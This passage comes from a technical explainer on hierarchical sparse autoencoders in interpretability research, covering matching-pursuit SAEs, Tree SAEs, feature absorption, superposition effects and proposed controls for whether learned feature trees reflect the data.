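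The learned families are often sensible but looser than strict nesting. A "marriage" latent has sublatents for marriage, engagement and divorce, although divorce is not a kind of marriage. A "Bay Area" latent has a sublatent for Stanford, which text can mention without referring to the region. When Muchane and colleagues trained the design on Gemma's unembeddings, most words barely activated the sublatents. For "Queen", a top-level latent for "king" had an activation of 0.53, and its sublatent had one of about −0.001. For "Chicago", however, a latent for US states had a strongly active sublatent for Midwestern states. The unembedding features were meaningful only after whitening, the rescaling that Park and colleagues also needed.

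### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder computes all latents at once, each from the full activation vector. Costa, Fel and colleagues instead adapt matching pursuit, a classic algorithm from signal processing, in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). Their MP-SAE has no separate encoder weights and works as follows:

1. Start with the residual r equal to the activation vector.
2. Find the latent whose direction d has the largest dot product with r.
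3. Add that dot product to the latent's activation, and subtract (d · r)d from r.
4. Repeat with the new residual.

After each subtraction, the residual is orthogonal to the latent just chosen. The method suits what the researchers call conditional orthogonality, in which concepts at different levels of a hierarchy are orthogonal but concepts at the same level may overlap.

Suppose "corgi" and "greyhound" are both orthogonal to "dog" and have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. An input contains "dog" at 0.9 and "corgi" at 0.6. A single linear readout along each direction gives 0.3 for "greyhound", even though the input doesn't contain it. Matching pursuit first picks "dog" at 0.9, then "corgi" at 0.6, which leaves a residual of zero, so "greyhound" stays inactive.

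Overlap between levels causes larger errors. If "corgi" also had a cosine of 0.5 with "dog", the first step would estimate "dog" at 1.2 and remove part of "corgi" with it. The second step would then estimate "corgi" at only 0.45.

Costa, Fel and colleagues tested this on 20 concepts with known directions. Eleven are parents, and three of those have three exclusive children each. The researchers varied the cosine between concepts at the same level:

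| Cosine within a level | MP-SAE | L1 and BatchTopK SAEs | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact recovery | Absorption | Avoids absorption in some runs, with negative overlap between siblings |
| 0.3 | Exact recovery | Absorption, some overlap recovered | Inconsistent |
| 0.6 | Levels kept apart, some overlap recovered | Some overlap recovered | Overlap not recovered |
| 0.9 | Levels kept apart, overlap mostly lost | Poor, some overlap between children recovered | Poor |

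The experiment also resolves a doubt about the earlier toy comparison by Bussmann and colleagues, in which the ordinary SAE may have lacked an automatic adjustment of its L1 penalty. Here the ordinary SAE had that adjustment, with a target of 1.36 active latents, and still showed absorption. It activated the right latents but gave parents too low a value when a child was present. This partial absorption leaves L0 unchanged, so a target for L0 can't prevent it.

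The success of MP-SAE is harder to interpret, because it differed from the other designs in more than the order in which it selected latents. It used tied weights, which remove absorption in the four-feature toy even with an ordinary encoder. It also had no target for L0 and kept adding latents until the residual was small or the set of active latents stopped changing. Matching pursuit alone doesn't rule out absorption. If "dog" and "corgi" have strength 1 whenever they are active, a dictionary with one direction for "dog" and another for the two combined reconstructs every input in one step.

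When Costa, Fel and colleagues tested MP-SAE on trained networks, they mainly used vision models. At the same number of active latents, MP-SAE reconstructed activations better than the other designs. Its directions overlapped more across the whole dictionary, but those it selected for the same input overlapped less. A small language model trained on children's stories showed the same pattern. This fits conditional orthogonality, but the algorithm would tend to produce it on any data, since subtracting one latent's contribution leaves little for a similar latent to explain. They describe MP-SAE as a tool for studying such structure, not as a superior SAE, and acknowledge that its assumption may not suit flat or entangled concepts well.

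### Matching pursuit under superposition

MP-SAEs had the best reconstruction in SynthSAEBench but the worst F1, and superposition helps explain why. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, and so more superposition, MP-SAEs explained more of the variance, while every other design explained less. But the MCC and F1 of MP-SAEs fell, so they were reconstructing the activations with the wrong latents.

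A rough calculation with 4,096 latents in random directions, unrelated to any feature, shows how this can happen. In 256 dimensions, the latent closest to a given residual has a cosine of about 0.23 with it, so subtracting its contribution removes about 5% of the residual's squared length. In 1,536 dimensions, it removes less than 1%. When many latents share few dimensions, each step can therefore reduce the error by adding some latent, whether or not that latent's feature is present. An ordinary encoder is less able to exploit these chance overlaps because it selects all its latents from one linear readout.

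The features in this benchmark have nearly orthogonal directions, so conditional orthogonality approximately holds. The failure shows that an encoder designed for trees can reconstruct tree-structured data very well without finding the tree. It is therefore weak evidence about whether the data contain a tree. With deeper trees, MP-SAEs again had the best reconstruction but poor latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a fixed number of steps instead of stopping early, which may have added unnecessary latents on some inputs.

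*Tree SAE* reports similar results on GPT-2 small, where MP-SAEs reconstructed activations best but did significantly worse than ordinary TopK SAEs on absorption and splitting.

### Pairs that fire together without belonging together

Latents can seem to form a hierarchy merely because they fire together. *Tree SAE* gives examples of unrelated latents with high activation coverage, the share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires.

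One supposed parent fired on 20% of tokens and had no recognisable meaning. Its decoder direction was close to the first principal component of the activations. Many narrower latents fired only when it did. The parent's frequency alone can't explain this, since only about 20% of an independent latent's firings would coincide with it. The dictionary's design may be part of the explanation, because a latent assigned to this parent can't fire without it.

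Another parent fired on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Two of the latents under it represented more specific time concepts, including one for "Monday". A third latent under it fired on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent was only weakly active on those words, but coverage counts any activation above zero. The same problem can occur in dictionaries without a built-in tree. In a Matryoshka SAE, the researchers found a pair of latents with a coverage of about 0.98 but unrelated meanings.

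They therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which the child fires, and treat its direction d* as the true direction of the child concept. The score for a pair is

min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

where the other two vectors are decoder directions. A high score means that both latents help to build the child concept. If "corgi" consists of "dog" and an equally strong, orthogonal difference, both dot products are 0.71. For the time latent and the political words, the second dot product is low.

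The new condition can't replace coverage. A latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe for "Monday" slightly better than the time latent did, but the prefix latent isn't a parent of "Monday". Coverage excludes it because it doesn't fire on all the relevant tokens.

The condition could also reject real parents that make up only a small part of their children. For example, the Gemma latent for "short" contains only a little of the direction for its first letter, so latents for similar words could easily match a "short" probe better than "starts with S" does.

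### Building and reassigning the tree

The dictionary in *Tree SAE* has two or four layers of latents. Each latent has either one parent in an earlier layer or none, and a gate sets a child's activation to zero unless its parent is active. The loss sums the reconstruction errors after each layer, as in a Matryoshka SAE. A child cannot fully absorb its assigned parent, because the child is inactive whenever the parent is. It can still partially absorb the parent, because any positive parent activation opens the gate, and only the layered loss discourages this.

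The researchers offer a proof that the gate and the layered loss together align the parent with the child concept. The proof considers only inputs that contain the child. The loss on those inputs is lowest when the parent latent points exactly along the child concept and leaves nothing for the child latent to do, so the proof doesn't show that the parent will be more general than the child. The parent's other inputs must be what keeps it general.

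A fixed tree would leave many children under parents that seldom fire. The method therefore revises the tree during training, at first every 3,000 steps and later less often:

1. For each possible parent, add up the training loss on the inputs where it fires. This is its capacity, C.
2. Give the next child to the parent with the highest C/(k + 1), where k is the number of children it has received so far. Continue until there are no children left.
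3. Compare the result with the current tree, and move latents that haven't fired for 10 million tokens to parents with too few children.

If four children are to be placed under three parents with capacities of 12, 6 and 2, the first parent gets three, the second gets one and the third gets none. Halfway through training, the remaining dead latents are allowed to fire without a parent. In a four-layer test, reassignment left almost no dead latents, while a fixed tree still had 8% dead latents in its third layer.

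None of these steps tests whether a child's meaning fits its parent. A latent receives children because it fires often or because the dictionary reconstructs its inputs badly. The children then learn whatever reduces the error on those inputs, which may be a subtype of the parent concept or something that tends to occur with it.

The main comparison used dictionaries of about 24,000 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with an L0 from 32 to 80. To score the hierarchy, the researchers sampled 100 parents from the more active half of each dictionary. A pair passed if the parent and child decoder directions were both among the five that best matched the child's probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more passing pairs than the other designs, whether the researchers used the built-in links or searched for pairs by coverage. The built-in links were slightly more accurate.

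Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and better in small dictionaries. They also reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. These results are stronger evidence for the design than the result for the hierarchical SAE, because the researchers matched the number of active latents in each layer to that of a Matryoshka SAE. The Tree SAE's advantage over the Matryoshka SAE on the hierarchy test is less surprising, because its gate guarantees coverage for every built-in pair.

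At the lowest L0, a two-layer Tree SAE had 26 active latents in its first layer and 6 in its second, so at most 6 of its built-in pairs could be active on an average token. The researchers list as a limitation that many latents are dead despite the reassignment, and they acknowledge that some built-in pairs still violate the reconstruction condition.

In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) instead place the links between dictionaries. They train a series of SAEs jointly and learn which latents in one SAE are the parents of latents in another.

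### Whether the tree comes from the data

A method that assigns a parent to every child will return a tree for any data, even data with no hierarchy. Jenatton and colleagues regarded this as an advantage, arguing that learned elements "have to match well the hierarchical prior" because training adapts them to it. For the same reason, a sensible-looking tree is weak evidence about the network. It is weaker still because people can find a connection between many pairs of related words, as the example of marriage and divorce suggests.

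Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* that researchers haven't agreed on what criteria a feature hierarchy must meet to be meaningful.

The most direct control would be to train the same design on a version of SynthSAEBench without trees and count the parent-child pairs it produces, which would show how many to expect by chance. If it produced nearly as many as with trees, the pairs it produces on a language model would be weak evidence of hierarchy.

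Nobody can rearrange a language model's features, but one could scramble the dictionary's tree instead, giving each child a random parent that fires about as often as its original parent and retraining the dictionary with those links fixed. If the scrambled tree reconstructed activations on new text as well as the original did, the original links would contain little information about the data. *Tree SAE* comes close to this control by training a dictionary with a fixed tree, but it uses that dictionary to compare the number of dead latents.

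One way to check the nesting is to count, in labelled text, how often the child concept occurs while the parent latent is inactive. Removing the gate from a trained dictionary would be less informative. If the child latent then fired without its parent, that would be weak evidence against the nesting, because training never corrected the child's encoder on inputs where the gate was closed.

Another test is to compare the dictionary with a taxonomy that was not used to train it. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* compares latents from vision models with the hierarchy of object categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Such a comparison needs a shuffled taxonomy as a baseline, like the one used in the work on unembeddings. It can confirm only the parts of a learned tree that match categories people have already written down.

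A dictionary could pass all these tests even if the concepts don't form a tree. "Blue square" has two parents, and so does a token that starts with S and ends with T. A tree can include only one of the two links, but that may be enough for it to beat a flat dictionary, which has none. A more specific test would compare the tree with a dictionary of the same size and L0 that allows several parents per latent. If the second dictionary reconstructed new text no better, a single parent per concept would be a reasonable description of the data.
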